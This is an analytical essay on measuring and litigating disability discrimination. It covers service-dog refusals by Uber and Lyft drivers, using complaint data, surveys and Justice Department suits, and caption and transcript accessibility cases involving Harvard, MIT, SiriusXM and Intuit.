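Uber argued that the riders' lawyers should consider the number of complaints relative to its total number of trips. The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2021), from an earlier suit against Uber, puts that total at 2.3 billion American trips in 2017 and 2018. Dividing 2.3 billion by the 11,295 complaints gives about one complaint for every 204,000 trips. The true rate was slightly higher because the trip total includes the first six weeks of 2017, before the complaint figures began.

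Some adjustment for growth is reasonable. If handlers' trips doubled and complaints stayed the same, the service would probably have improved. But Uber's calculation uses all trips, including those with no service dog for a driver to refuse. The risk to handlers depends on how many of the 2.3 billion trips they requested. If they requested one in every 1,000, the 11,295 complaints would amount to 0.5% of their trips. At one in 10,000, the figure would be 4.9%, and at one in 50,000, about 25%. Uber may not know the real share, because riders don't have to declare a service dog.

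The complaint rate can also fall while the risk of refusal stays the same. Suppose people in one city take a million trips in a year, and service-dog handlers request 1,000 rides. Drivers refuse 200 of those requests, and half of the refused riders complain, which makes 100 complaints per million trips. The next year, total trips rise to 1.2 million, but handlers request only 800 rides because some have given up on the app. Drivers still refuse one in five, or 160, and 40% of those riders complain. That makes 64 complaints, or about 53 per million trips. Uber's measure has fallen by almost half, although a handler is just as likely to be refused as before.

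The riders' lawyers proposed comparing cancellation rates for three groups: blind riders with service animals, blind riders without them, and Uber riders in general. Including blind riders without dogs helps because drivers may cancel on blind riders for reasons unrelated to a dog, such as trouble finding each other outside a busy station. If drivers cancelled on 6% of all riders, 10% of blind riders without dogs and 30% of blind riders with dogs, the best estimate of the dog's effect would be 20 percentage points rather than 24.

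According to the lawyers' letter, Uber refused to disclose the comparative cancellation rates. These would have been a much better measure than complaints per trip, mainly because they don't rely on riders to complain. But a count of drivers' cancellations alone would miss Linda MacLeod's trip in Washington, where the driver left and she had to cancel the ride herself. It would also miss drivers who falsely reported a no-show. The analysis should include every request that ended without a ride, and compare requests from similar places and times of day.

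Uber would also need to know which riders belonged in each group. It could ask blind riders for permission to include their trips, but volunteers might have had worse experiences than other riders. An optional self-identification feature would help identify handlers, but it would miss those who preferred not to tell the company.

Another approach would be to compare the same people with and without a dog. The Justice Department's complaint against Uber contains several informal comparisons of this kind. Julie Tamez, who is blind, travelled without a guide dog from May 2023 to April 2025 and allegedly never had an Uber driver arrive and then refuse to take her. After she got a new dog that month, at least 12 drivers refused her because of it before the government sued in September 2025. Ryan Honick, who had no service dog between January 2024 and March 2025, also alleges that drivers routinely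 refuse him with a dog but not without one.

These comparisons help rule out that drivers were objecting to something else about the rider, or that the rider lived in a bad area. They are still allegations about people the government chose for its case. Uber could test the pattern on a larger scale by looking at riders who recently started or stopped using a dog and agreed to share the date.

The complaint also alleges that Valerie Hyatt used Uber about 19 times in October 2024 and that drivers refused her at least four times after learning about her dog. That is about one trip in five, close to the rates from the Lyft volunteers, but one rider's trips over one month are too few to confirm those rates.

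### From "ever refused" to the risk on each ride

Guide Dogs for the Blind, one of the largest guide-dog schools in North America, surveyed former students in the United States and Canada for its *Rideshare Survey Report*. It put a link to the 16-question survey in its newsletter for former students in January and February 2023. Of the 185 people who responded, 83% said a ride-hailing driver had refused them at some point. The school found no clear pattern by age, sex or race, although a sample this small could easily miss one.

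The Seeing Eye's *Public Access Barriers for Guide Dog Teams* (2024) reports a larger survey, which the guide-dog school conducted in the same two countries in October and November 2023. It covered more than 500 handlers, including people whose dogs had trained elsewhere. More than 75% used ride-hailing with their dogs. Of those users, about 80% had been refused a ride because of the dog, and about 40% said this happened at least a quarter of the time.

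People with a bad experience to report may have been more likely to answer either survey. But the "ever refused" figures would be hard to interpret even with a perfect sample, because a small risk adds up over many rides. If drivers refuse 5% of the time, a rider has a 95% chance of avoiding a refusal on any one ride. The chance of avoiding one on 35 rides in a row is 0.95 multiplied by itself 35 times, or about 17%. The chance of at least one refusal is therefore:

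1 − 0.95^35 ≈ 83%

That matches the Guide Dogs for the Blind figure. But much lower and much higher risks can produce the same result, depending on how often people ride:

| Risk of refusal per ride | Rides needed for about an 83% chance of at least one refusal | Chance of at least one refusal in a year of weekly rides |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 176 | 41% |
| 5% | 35 | 93% |
| 25% | 6 | More than 99.9% |

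In the Guide Dogs for the Blind survey, 35% of respondents used ride-hailing weekly, 7% daily and 25% once a month. At a 5% risk per ride, a weekly user would pass 35 rides in about eight months and a monthly user in almost three years. The survey didn't establish how many rides each person had taken, so nobody can calculate a single risk per ride from the 83% figure.

The calculation also assumes that every ride carries the same, independent risk of refusal. Real risks probably vary a lot between neighbourhoods and riders. Suppose that half of handlers never face refusals and the other half face a 10% risk on every ride. The average risk is still 5%, but after 35 rides, only about 49% of handlers would have had at least one refusal. Refusals may also cluster, for instance when an app matches a rider with the same unwilling driver again.

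The Seeing Eye's question about frequency is more informative. If 40% of users are refused at least 25% of the time, the average refusal rate across all users must be at least 10%, even if nobody else is ever refused. A uniform 5% risk can't explain those answers, because only about one user in 400 would then have five or more refusals in 20 rides by chance. Either many users face a risk well above 5%, or the survey greatly overstates how often refusals happen.

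Respondents probably overstate refusals somewhat, because a driver who speeds away is easier to remember than ten who drove normally. The people refused most often may also use the apps less, so the refusal rate across all rides could be lower than the average rider's rate. But memory would have to be very unreliable to turn a risk of 1% or 2% into these answers. The Lyft volunteers' reports and the Seeing Eye survey have different weaknesses, and both suggest that refusals were common for many handlers.

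The surveys also include evidence that handlers change their behaviour, which affects every other count. More than half of the American respondents to the Seeing Eye survey said they sometimes left their guide dogs at home because of earlier refusals. In the complaint against Uber, Mary Wilson says she leaves her dog at home for crucial appointments and in bad weather, although using a cane is slower and makes her very anxious. A trip without the dog can't produce a service-animal complaint, so Uber would record fewer complaints if more handlers left their dogs at home.

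Guide Dogs for the Blind asked people an open question about whether and why they hesitated to take their dogs on rides. More than 46% described anxiety, stress or other psychological effects, 27% described losing social activities, and about 16% mentioned costs such as a missed flight. These percentages depend on what people thought to write. Someone who had lost money but wrote only about stress would be missing from the 16%.

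Other answers were more positive. More than 90% of Seeing Eye respondents had met courteous drivers who gave great service. About half said that access barriers of all kinds had no significant effect on them or their work with their dogs. These answers help balance the worst accounts, though respondents could have been refused often and still reported no significant effect if they found another car and got on with the day.

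The Seeing Eye reported similar refusal rates in the United States and Canada. This suggests the problem isn't unique to American law or drivers, although the survey can't show whether either country's rules work better.

### Refusals that never reach the records

Before a refusal enters a company's complaint count, the rider has to recognise it, find the trip in the app and finish the complaint. The company then has to classify it correctly. If a fifth of the remaining refusals dropped out at each of these four stages, about 41 out of 100 would be counted.

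It can be difficult for someone who can't see the driver to recognise a refusal. The American Foundation for the Blind's *The Role of Guide Dogs in 2022 and Beyond* surveyed 284 guide-dog users and also used interviews and focus groups. One participant, who described hearing a car arrive and quickly pull away before the app announced a new driver, said, "You can't help but think that the dog is the reason." The suspicion is reasonable, but the driver might have stopped in the wrong place. Some riders will complain about an innocent cancellation, and others won't report a real refusal because they can't prove it.

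About 80% of the ride-hailing users in the Seeing Eye survey had had a driver leave and cancel without saying anything. A sighted companion can help by acting as a witness. One Lyft volunteer's companion saw the driver look at the dog and then cancel, but Lyft still only warned the driver.

Lyft's app could make a refusal hard to report even when the driver's reason was obvious. Volunteers in both NFB reports said that rides cancelled by drivers disappeared from their trip history. One volunteer was on the phone to a driver directly in front of him when the driver saw the dog, said "no, no, no, no dog" and drove off. The volunteer couldn't report it through the app because the ride was no longer there. Some of the clearest refusals would therefore have been harder to report than trips where the driver took the passenger but complained about the dog all the way.

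Blind riders had trouble with Lyft's complaint form because it used a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. One volunteer had to pick out photographs of buses, which her phone's screen reader couldn't identify. She had enough vision to guess, but a totally blind person might have been stuck. Another found that the audio version expired too quickly. In the later report, a volunteer again described the CAPTCHA as inaccessible.

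Complaining to Lyft by phone was also difficult. One person waited ten minutes for an answer and couldn't check whether the employee had written the complaint down accurately. Another heard a recording that gave a web address, and then the call ended. These problems probably reduced the number of complaints at the time, though Lyft may have fixed them since 2020.

According to Uber (2023), by July 2023 riders could reach the complaint screen from the account menu as well as from the trip, so they should have been able to complain even when they couldn't find the cancelled trip. The company told riders not to use its emergency safety line to report past refusals.

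The Justice Department alleges that many disabled Uber riders no longer report every incident because they rarely get a meaningful response. The lawyers for blind riders called this "complaint fatigue". One Lyft volunteer had reported at least four refusals in eight months. Lyft then removed one driver and warned three. James Rath, who is legally blind, alleges that Lyft didn't follow up on a complaint he made through its chat feature until he posted about it on social media. Lyft disputes the government's case.

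Campaigns can also increase the number of complaints. In their 2020 letter, the lawyers asked riders to report every incident to Uber so that unreported refusals wouldn't distort the figures. If many riders did so, complaints could have risen without any change in how drivers behaved. Repairing a company's complaint form might have the same effect, and it would be unfair to treat the increase as a sign of worse service.

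Companies could find some unreported refusals themselves. An app has the rider's messages, the car's location and the time of the cancellation. It could flag a trip for review when a driver cancels soon after receiving a message about a guide dog, or stops beside a rider who has previously reported service-animal refusals and then leaves. A flag shouldn't lead to automatic punishment, because the driver may have had another reason, such as a flat tyre. But checking a sample of flagged trips would let the company estimate how many refusals riders don't report.

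In its suit against Lyft, the U.S. Department of Justice is seeking $53 million for disabled people who faced discrimination and complained to the company or the department. A rider who gave up on complaining because the trip had vanished from the app may not be compensated.

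## Complaints, settlements and agency decisions over captions and transcripts

Lawsuits over captions also depend on someone noticing and reporting a problem, so they can't show how often captions fail. But they provide detail that complaint totals lack, because plaintiffs have to identify the recordings and a settlement has to define an acceptable caption. In the earlier cases, many recordings had no captions or transcripts. As automatic captions spread, the argument shifted towards whether the text was good enough.

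### The suits against Harvard and MIT

In February 2015, the National Association of the Deaf and four deaf or hard-of-hearing people sued Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) over the universities' free online lectures, courses and podcasts. They relied on Title III of the ADA and section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bans disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. They asked for court orders requiring accurate captions but not for damages, according to DREDF's *National Association of the Deaf Sues Harvard and MIT for Discrimination*, an announcement from one of the legal groups behind the suits.

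The National Association of the Deaf's *Class Action Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2015) names 13 Harvard platforms. The complaint alleges that most of the 39 videos in a YouTube series on science and cooking had no captions, nor did a question-and-answer session with Bill Gates that had 924,292 views. It also alleges that the captions on Sheryl Sandberg's 2012 address to business school graduates were inaccurate. Some recordings in a collection of 139, which totaled more than 135 hours of audio, had no transcripts.

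Two of the plaintiffs, C. Wayne Dore and Christy Smith, tried the platforms partly out of personal interest and partly as testers for the case. Dore reported missing or faulty captions on 11 platforms and Smith on 12. Their reports are fairly strong evidence that the problem went beyond one careless department, and Harvard could easily check them by opening the same videos. But the testers chose what to watch, so their reports don't measure the share of Harvard's thousands of recordings that lacked usable captions.

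The Verge's *Harvard and MIT sued for neglecting people with disabilities in online courses* (2015) noted that some of the worst captions came from YouTube's automatic system rather than from the universities. Christine Griffin, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, replied that this did not matter because the universities had "the ability and authority" to make sure that their videos had accurate captions. Her answer fits the ADA, which makes the organisation responsible whatever tool it uses. A survey that only checked whether the caption button worked would have counted those videos as accessible.

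Harvard would not comment on the case but said it was waiting for guidance from the Justice Department. MIT said it would caption its most popular courses and its new material.

### Harvard's attempts to end the case

Harvard asked the court to dismiss the suit, or at least to pause it until the Justice Department issued rules on website accessibility. The federal government opposed the request. In February 2016, Magistrate Judge Katherine Robertson recommended that the case go ahead. She saw "nothing novel" in the claim that an organisation violates section 504 when it gives deaf people no meaningful access to speech (Robertson, 2016, *Report and Recommendation Regarding Defendants’ Motion to Stay or Dismiss*). Another judge adopted her recommendation in November 2016.

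A pause could have lasted a very long time. The Justice Department didn't issue its website standard until 2024, and the standard doesn't cover private universities such as Harvard.

After about a year of failed settlement talks, Harvard tried again in June 2018, now arguing that Title III covers physical places and that the plaintiffs had not connected its websites closely enough to one. Federal appeals courts covering New England, New York and Illinois, among other states, have applied Title III beyond physical places, while several others, including the one covering California, require some connection to a physical place. This disagreement matters less for a university, which has lecture halls, than for a podcast service that exists only as an app.

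Harvard also invoked section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for content that other people create. The plaintiffs replied that the law covered harmful content, not missing captions. Robertson (2019), in *Memorandum and Order Regarding Defendants’ Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings*, found no legal support for that distinction, although she called the plaintiffs' plea for access "compelling". She held that Harvard was not liable for other people's videos that it merely embedded in its own pages. She could not yet decide whether the protection also covered videos posted by students and professors, because that depended on how far Harvard had helped to create them.

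Harvard may be liable if one of its departments records a visiting speaker and posts the video without captions. Under this ruling, it is not liable if the department embeds the same uncaptioned lecture from the speaker's own channel, even though a deaf student cannot follow the lecture in either case.

Robertson let most of the case continue, including the claims about inaccurate captions, and ruled the same way in the MIT case that day. But at this stage a judge only decides whether the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. The court never decided whether any particular caption was inaccurate, or how accurate a caption has to be. Harvard could still have argued at trial that captioning everything would be an undue burden. The court had set a trial for 2019, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Association of the Deaf v. Harvard University*,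 but the two sides settled before then.

### Captions as accurate as a vendor's

The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Consent Decree* (2020) in the Harvard case requires captions "at an accuracy rate equal to that offered by a vendor captioning service", and gives 3PlayMedia as an example of a vendor. The captions must also identify speakers, include music, laughter and other sounds, and follow industry standards for timing, completeness and placement. The decree does not mention automatic captions. The same court's *Consent Decree* (2020) in the MIT case has the same accuracy standard.

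Under these terms, a university can use ASR only if the result is as accurate as a vendor's captions, so having YouTube's automatic captions isn't enough by itself. This seems sensible for a settlement that has to last several years, because the required accuracy rises as vendors improve. But neither decree gives a number. To prove that a lecture's automatic captions fell short, someone might have to order a vendor's captions for comparison, which the university could have posted instead.

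The deadlines differ slightly:

| Recordings | Harvard | MIT |
|---|---|---|
| New | Captions on anything posted from December 1, 2019 | Captions on posting, starting 60 days after the decree took effect |
| Posted from January 2019 until then | Within two years, or sooner on request | Within one year, or sooner on request |
| Posted before 2019 | On request, within five business days | On request, within seven business days |
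| Reported to have missing or faulty captions | 10 business days to fix the problem | Seven business days to fix the problem |

Captioning old videos only on request saves money on recordings that nobody watches. But a deaf person has to decide from a title whether a lecture is worth requesting and then wait about a week, while a hearing person can skim five lectures in an afternoon. The universities may also remove a video if they have first made a good-faith effort to caption it, which treats deaf and hearing viewers equally but leaves everyone without the lecture.

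The National Association of the Deaf promised not to encourage people to request captions for recordings they did not personally want to watch. The universities had a reasonable interest in avoiding thousands of requests made only to pressure them. The promise also made it harder for the association to organise a systematic check of older material, as Dore and Smith had done before the suit.

The decrees don't help much with live captions or university teaching. Harvard agreed to provide "industry-standard live captioning" for online broadcasts of university-wide events such as graduation, and to consider requests for other events of high interest. MIT made a similar promise. Its decree excludes web pages for its own students' classes because the university handles those through its student accommodation process. A deaf student who wants CART in a seminar would still have to request it through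 that process.

Both universities had to report to the association every six months on how many caption requests they received and how they handled reported errors. These reports could show how often captions failed after the settlement, but they are confidential. Harvard's decree expired in August 2023, three and a half years after it took effect. The court can no longer enforce the decree's deadlines, although the ADA still applies.

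Harvard and MIT consistently denied breaking the law, and the decrees state that they are not admissions. The decrees are good evidence of what the universities agreed to do, but not of how bad the captions had been. The court awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $1,575,000 in the Harvard case, and MIT agreed not to oppose fees of up to $1,050,000. Those sums paid for years of legal work and do not measure the harm to viewers. Harvard adopted its digital accessibility policy a month after losing most of its second motion, so the suit probably had some effect before the settlement, although the university may already have been drafting the policy.

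### Podcast transcripts at SiriusXM and Pandora

Podcasts are a simpler case than live meetings because the recording is finished before anyone hears it. A company has time to correct the text, and listeners don't face the delay that troubles viewers of live television. But a transcript has to identify speakers more often than video captions do, because there is no picture to show who is speaking.

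In 2021, the National Association of the Deaf and several deaf and hard-of-hearing people sued the podcast providers SiriusXM, Pandora and Stitcher. None of the podcasts on their platforms had transcripts, according to *National Association of the Deaf v. SiriusXM*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Disability Rights Advocates. The plaintiffs argued that producing transcripts was simple and that software could do it, according to The Daily Moth's *Update on lawsuit against SiriusXM over transcripts*. At that point, automation helped the plaintiffs' case by making it harder for the companies to say that transcripts were too expensive.

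The settlement, filed as a consent decree in federal court in New York on November 16, 2026, requires more than unedited software output. *SiriusXM and Pandora Agree to Provide High-Quality Podcast Transcripts* (Maccarone, 2026) lists the terms for podcasts that the companies own or license. Transcripts must identify speakers, include laughter, music and sound effects, and have proper punctuation, capitalization and paragraph breaks. The companies must also give the software lists of names and phrases that come up in particular podcasts.

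A person must review and edit the automatic transcripts of 30 podcasts, which the plaintiffs will choose from the 50 highest-earning. Automatic transcripts are enough for the rest if they meet the other requirements. This is a compromise between cost and quality. Popular podcasts probably account for a large share of listening, so editing 30 of them may help more people than editing 30 at random. But someone who follows a small podcast about living with diabetes will have to rely on an automatic transcript, where a mistake could do more harm than in a celebrity interview.

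The word lists should help with the host's surname or the title of a regular feature. They won't do much for errors that still leave a believable sentence. A human editor listening to the recording is more likely to catch those.

SiriusXM and Pandora must evaluate the quality of their transcripts and look for the best available transcription vendor every year, so the standard should rise as the technology improves, as with Harvard and MIT. The result will depend on what the companies measure, because word error rate doesn't cover speaker labels and sounds, two of the main improvements in the settlement. The companies would have to check these separately on a sample of episodes. They could also ask deaf readers if they can follow a conversation among four hosts.

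The agreement also includes $1.5 million in payments, according to *SiriusXM Podcast Accessibility Case Ends With $1.5 Million Agreement* (Harrison, 2026). Nick Kiego, the head of the National Association of the Deaf, hopes the agreement will be a benchmark for other podcast providers. Competitors may well copy it to avoid being sued, but a settlement binds only the companies that sign it. This one also leaves open whether an unedited automatic transcript would have met the ADA's effective-communication duty. A smaller podcast company could argue that such a transcript is good enough, and a court would then have to examine that company's transcripts and resources.

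### A deaf applicant's video interview

A 2025 complaint is more directly relevant to the worry that automatic captions give organisations a reason to refuse human ones. It concerns a deaf and Indigenous woman, identified as D.K., who worked in customer service at the financial software company Intuit and applied for promotion to seasonal manager. Intuit used a video interview system made by HireVue. A recording of a person read out the instructions and questions, and D.K. answered on video.

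According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), D.K. had worked at Intuit for several years, received positive feedback about her communication and earned annual bonuses for her performance. She asked for a human captioner for the interview, but Intuit allegedly refused because HireVue's software had subtitles. New England Biz Law Update (2025) reports that she found no option to turn the subtitles on when the interview began and had to use the automatic captions in Google's Chrome browser, which were sometimes incomplete or wrong.

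Intuit rejected her. The feedback, which she believes was automatically generated, advised her to "practice active listening" and to give more concise and direct answers. In an account published by the ACLU of Oklahoma, she calls the comment "deeply offensive" to a deaf woman.

The American Civil Liberties Union and three other legal groups filed the complaint on March 19, 2025, with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, according to Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025). The complaint alleges disability and race discrimination. Intuit and HireVue denied the allegations. Intuit said it gives all applicants reasonable accommodations, and HireVue said Intuit had not used HireVue's AI assessment in this interview.

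The complaint makes two arguments about automation, and HireVue's answer mostly affects one of them. The lawyers argue that the system was unlikely to recognise a deaf applicant's speech accurately and so was likely to score her lower. That is generally plausible, since speech recognition in the *EvolveCaptions* test made far more errors with deaf speakers. But that test did not involve HireVue's product, and if no AI scored D.K.'s answers, transcription errors could not have lowered her score.

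The argument about captions doesn't depend on how anyone scored the interview. Title I would have allowed Intuit to choose subtitles over a human captioner if the subtitles worked. If D.K. is right that they were missing, Intuit refused her request because of a feature she could not use. Someone at the company could have prevented this by opening a test interview and checking for the subtitle button.

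Intuit may not have needed a live captioner for the questions. They were recorded, so someone could have captioned them in advance and checked every word. Giving her the questions in writing would have been cheaper still. A live conversation with a hiring manager would have been much harder to caption well.

The feedback about listening might mean that D.K. misread a question because the captions were wrong, or it might be generic advice that many rejected candidates received. To find out, investigators would need the recording of her answers, any saved browser captions, and the feedback other applicants got. They could check the accommodation claim more easily, using her messages with Intuit and her interview settings.

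The account remains an allegation until an agency or a court makes findings. The federal commission keeps its investigations confidential unless a case goes to court, so disputes like this one can end without the public learning what the investigators found.

### The FCC and automatic captions

In 2018, the FCC ruled that companies could provide captioned telephone service using only automatic speech recognition, although each company still had to apply for certification. Automatic captions give callers more privacy, because no human captioner has to listen while a deaf person discusses test results with a doctor. They also cost less for the federal fund that pays for the service.

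The FCC made this decision five years before MITRE's working group began looking for a standard way to compare the captions. The FCC could have asked for common tests of human and automatic services first. That would have delayed a cheaper and more private option, but callers would have known whether automatic captions were less accurate.

In 2019, the National Association of the Deaf and other groups petitioned the FCC for measurable standards for live television captions and for guidance on how broadcasters could use automatic speech recognition under the existing rules. The FCC's four caption standards still do not require a specific accuracy percentage.

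Later evidence partly supports the petition. Viewers in the study by Thompson and colleagues preferred automatic captions to the slower broadcast ones, but few transcripts of either kind met the usual threshold for good captions. The advocates were therefore right that viewers needed better standards. These should cover delay as well as accuracy and apply to human captioners too.

The FCC's October 2022 report to Congress on accessible communications covered video meetings. *Video Conferencing Caption Quality Addressed in the Latest CVAA Report* (2022), a summary by the captioning company Aberdeen, describes improvements in Zoom, Microsoft Teams and other services, such as "spotlighting", which makes it clearer who is speaking. It also relays comments to the FCC from deaf and hard-of-hearing advocates, who were concerned that automatic captions are sometimes incomplete or late and that even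 slight delays can cause "cognitive overload". The FCC did not measure the captions itself.

Aberdeen also says that automatic captions in meeting apps have an error rate of 5% to 10%, which would mean roughly 8 to 15 errors a minute at 150 words a minute. It gives no source and has a commercial interest in showing that automatic captions are weak. The range is believable as an average for 2022, given what Kuhn and colleagues measured on lectures the following year.

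The advocates also told the FCC that people with hearing loss rely more on nonverbal information, so someone who can't see a speaker's face may fall behind even with captions. An accuracy test would not measure this problem, and more accurate captions would only partly solve it. Meeting hosts can help by asking people to keep their cameras on and speak one at a time.

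## Court cases over refused rides

American courts have repeatedly held that the ADA covers Uber and Lyft. But no court seems to have decided after a trial whether either company discriminated against riders with service dogs. The blind riders' main suit against Uber ended in a settlement, and the government's suits against both companies are still in progress.

### The 2014 suit against Uber

The California branch of the National Federation of the Blind and several blind riders sued Uber in September 2014. They alleged that drivers refused or mistreated their service dogs and gave the riders unfairly low ratings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Federation of the Blind of California v. Uber Technologies*. They also said Uber charged them improper cancellation fees.

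Uber asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs had no right to sue and that the company was not a "public accommodation", the ADA's term for businesses such as shops and hotels. In April 2015, Judge Nathanael Cousins let the case continue. He held that discrimination by some drivers was enough for the riders to sue, even if other drivers accepted dogs. He put off deciding whether the ADA covered Uber, and the sides settled before he had to rule on it.

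The court approved the settlement in December 2016, and Uber denied breaking any law. Disability Rights Advocates' *Settlement Agreement and Release* required every driver to agree, through a pop-up notice, to carry service animals before using the app again. Uber also had to email drivers every three months with photographs of blind people and their guide dogs. It had to permanently remove any driver who knowingly refused someone because of a service animal, and to remove a driver after plausible complaints on more than one occasion, regardless of what the driver knew or intended. A removed driver might be able to appeal to a private arbitrator, whose decision could bind Uber.

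Under the settlement, Uber had to review every complaint, try to finish within a week and tell the rider whether it had removed the driver. It had to refund cancellation charges and give the rider a $25 credit for each driver it removed. It could not charge for dog hair, and could charge for an animal's bodily fluids only from the third mess. Some of these improvements may not have outlasted the settlement. In the government's 2025 complaint, Michael May and Ryan Dour both say that Uber doesn't tell them the results of its investigations.

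Uber also had to send the riders' lawyers anonymised complaint data, including the ratings drivers gave riders who complained. A monitor, the retired judge Margaret Nagle, reviewed the data and could propose changes. Uber had to pay her up to $50,000 over three and a half years, or about $14,000 a year, to monitor a nationwide service, though the riders' lawyers could ask for more. The National Federation of the Blind ran its own test rides on Uber but could not publish the results, which probably explains why its public reports cover only Lyft.

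### How Uber could comply while refusals continued

The settlement was due to last three and a half years. It would run for five if the monitor found, or the two sides agreed, that Uber had not substantially complied in the second or third year. In 2020 the riders' lawyers asked Judge Cousins to extend the settlement and impose new policies on Uber, but he refused that July.

The monitor had not recommended an extension, and the riders' lawyers did not allege that Uber had broken the agreement. They argued that discrimination remained pervasive. Judge Cousins replied that their own data suggested a decrease, "albeit only slightly", and that they could file a new suit. The Congressional Research Service reports that he found Uber in "substantial compliance", but in his order in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he held only that the riders had not shown a lack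 of substantial compliance.

The settlement mostly required Uber to take specific steps, such as sending emails and reviewing complaints, and set no maximum refusal rate, so Uber could comply while refusals continued. If reported refusals rose by more than 7.5% from one period to the next, Uber only had to send data to the lawyers more often.

The rule about repeat complaints had a similar weakness. If service-dog handlers request one trip in every 10,000, a driver who makes 2,000 trips a year would meet a service dog about once every five years. He could refuse the first handler, say he hadn't noticed the dog, and stop driving for Uber long before anyone made a second complaint. The rule against knowing refusals should apply the first time, but only if Uber has enough evidence that he knew about the dog.

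A tougher settlement could have stayed in force until the refusal rate fell below an agreed level. Uber might reasonably have objected that it could not control every driver. The parties would also have needed a better measure of refusals than complaints, such as independent test rides.

### The Justice Department's earlier settlements

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department alleged that Lyft drivers regularly refused to help passengers stow wheelchairs and walkers that fold to fit in an ordinary car. In a 2020 settlement, Lyft agreed to train its drivers, discipline those who refused, and report to the department for three years. It paid $42,000 to four people and $40,000 in civil penalties. It also agreed to refund cancellation fees and give a $10 credit to disabled people whom drivers refused.

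The department's 2026 suit against Lyft includes similar allegations about events after those three years. Jodie Simon, who has mobility disabilities after a car accident, says several Lyft drivers in a row refused her in May 2024 because of her wheelchair, according to ABC News. Her account is a reason to doubt that the changes solved the problem, though one rider's account can't show that drivers behaved worse once the reporting ended.

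The department's 2021 suit against Uber was about wait-time fees, which the app charges when a passenger takes more than a few minutes to reach the car. Some disabled people need longer to get there or to board. The department alleged that Uber charged them even when it knew their disability was the reason for the delay, and refunded the fees inconsistently. Uber settled in 2022 after the judge refused to dismiss the case. Disabled riders can now certify online that they need more time, and the app will waive the fees. More than 65,000 Uber users shared several million dollars in compensation.

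Wait-time fees are easier to fix than refusals because Uber controls the billing. Once Uber has recorded that a rider is exempt, its software can waive the fee on every trip. Refusals depend on how each driver responds to a service dog. The two problems overlap when Uber bills a rider whose driver refused the dog, and changing the billing rules could at least prevent many of those charges.

### *United States v. Uber*

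The Justice Department filed its broadest case against Uber on September 11, 2025, in federal court in San Francisco. In *United States Department of Justice Sues Uber for $125 Million*, the National Federation of the Blind credits the suit to its members' reports to the department. Members had also protested outside both companies' San Francisco offices in October 2024. The department is seeking the $125 million for people who faced discrimination and had already complained to Uber or the department, along with a civil penalty and court orders to change how Uber operates.

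The complaint names 17 riders, 13 of whom travel with service dogs. Mary Wilson says a driver in Washington refused to take her guide dog in January 2023, even after she explained the law. She called the police, and it took at least 45 minutes to persuade him. In Texas, a driver allegedly swore at Julie Tamez and drove off while she and her guide dog were still partly in the car.

The other four riders have different disabilities. J.E., a seven-year-old amputee, was leaving his brother's birthday party in the Bronx when the driver of a large SUV said his folding wheelchair wouldn't fit. His mother says she later saw the same driver load another group's large double wagon. Vincent Coleman, whose neurological condition affects his walking and speech, says a driver left him in his driveway because she thought something might happen to him in her car.

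The Justice Department also alleges that Uber itself breaks the law by charging improper fees, capping refunds, training drivers poorly and failing to deal with drivers who discriminate. Linda MacLeod says three drivers refused her guide dog on one evening in November 2023, and that all three kept driving for Uber after she complained. Her account could be strong evidence, because Uber can check its records for her complaint and what it did about each driver. The records might also show that Uber warned the drivers, or that the drivers gave different accounts.

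Uber asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to dismiss the case. Magistrate Judge Sallie Kim rejected all of Uber's arguments in the *Order on Motion to Dismiss* of March 5, 2026.

#### "A technology company"

Uber argued that the ADA's transport provision did not cover it, because it was a technology company whose apps connect users with people offering rides, food and delivery. Judge Kim wrote that every court to consider this argument had "soundly rejected" it. In 2020, another judge in the same district had said the argument "strains credulity", since Uber advertised itself as a "transportation system".

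Uber relied on court rulings that Expedia and Priceline did not operate hotels under local tax laws, and that the car-sharing site Turo was not a rental company under a California statute. Kim found these cases irrelevant because they involved different laws and services. The comparison with hotels is also weak because a traveller on Expedia picks the hotel, whereas Uber picks the driver and sets the fare.

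Uber probably has little chance of winning later with the argument that it is not primarily in the transport business. In a 2021 case brought by wheelchair users, a judge held that no reasonable juror could accept that argument, which went further than assuming that the allegations were true. An appeals court could still disagree.

#### A pattern or isolated incidents

The Justice Department can sue over a "pattern or practice" of discrimination, but it must show that discrimination was the company's "standard operating procedure" rather than a few isolated acts. Uber argued that the riders' accounts were too few to show this, given its huge number of drivers. It cited a case against a gym chain with hundreds of locations, in which a judge had found that incidents involving four people at five sites were not enough.

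The law sets no minimum number of incidents for a pattern. The U.S. Department of Justice pointed to cases that had gone ahead with few examples, including one with five incidents at three housing complexes containing 458 apartments. According to the department's *United States' Opposition to Uber's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2026), Uber also wanted statistical evidence, but the department replied that it did not need any at this stage. Kim decided that repeated incidents involving 17 people, together with Uber's alleged handling of them, were enough to infer a pattern.

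Her decision seems right for the start of a case, when Uber has most of the relevant data. But Uber's point will matter more at trial, because the department chose the 17 riders and their accounts can't establish how often drivers refuse service dogs. Comparing cancellation rates for blind riders with and without dogs would help, and the government can now seek those records from Uber.

The department could also point to Uber's own policies. Uber's written rules tell drivers to accept service dogs, so a refusal breaks them. But if Uber regularly bills riders after refusals or keeps the drivers who refused, those would be company practices, and the department could prove them without knowing the exact refusal rate.

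#### Responsibility for drivers

The department can also sue over discrimination that raises "an issue of general public importance". Uber challenged this part of the case too, arguing that it was not responsible for what its drivers did. A business is generally liable for wrongs that its employees or agents commit as part of their work. Uber said the government had not alleged facts showing that drivers were acting in that role when they refused passengers.

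Uber's argument has some force, since it treats drivers as independent contractors and forbids them to refuse service animals. But the government alleges that Uber controls much of the job: it sets fares and vehicle standards, limits how long drivers can work without a break, and can ban them. To drive for Uber Comfort, drivers need at least 100 completed trips and a rating of 4.85. Kim held that these and other allegations, if true, showed enough control to make Uber liable for its drivers. She also found that the government had adequately alleged that Uber itself discriminated.

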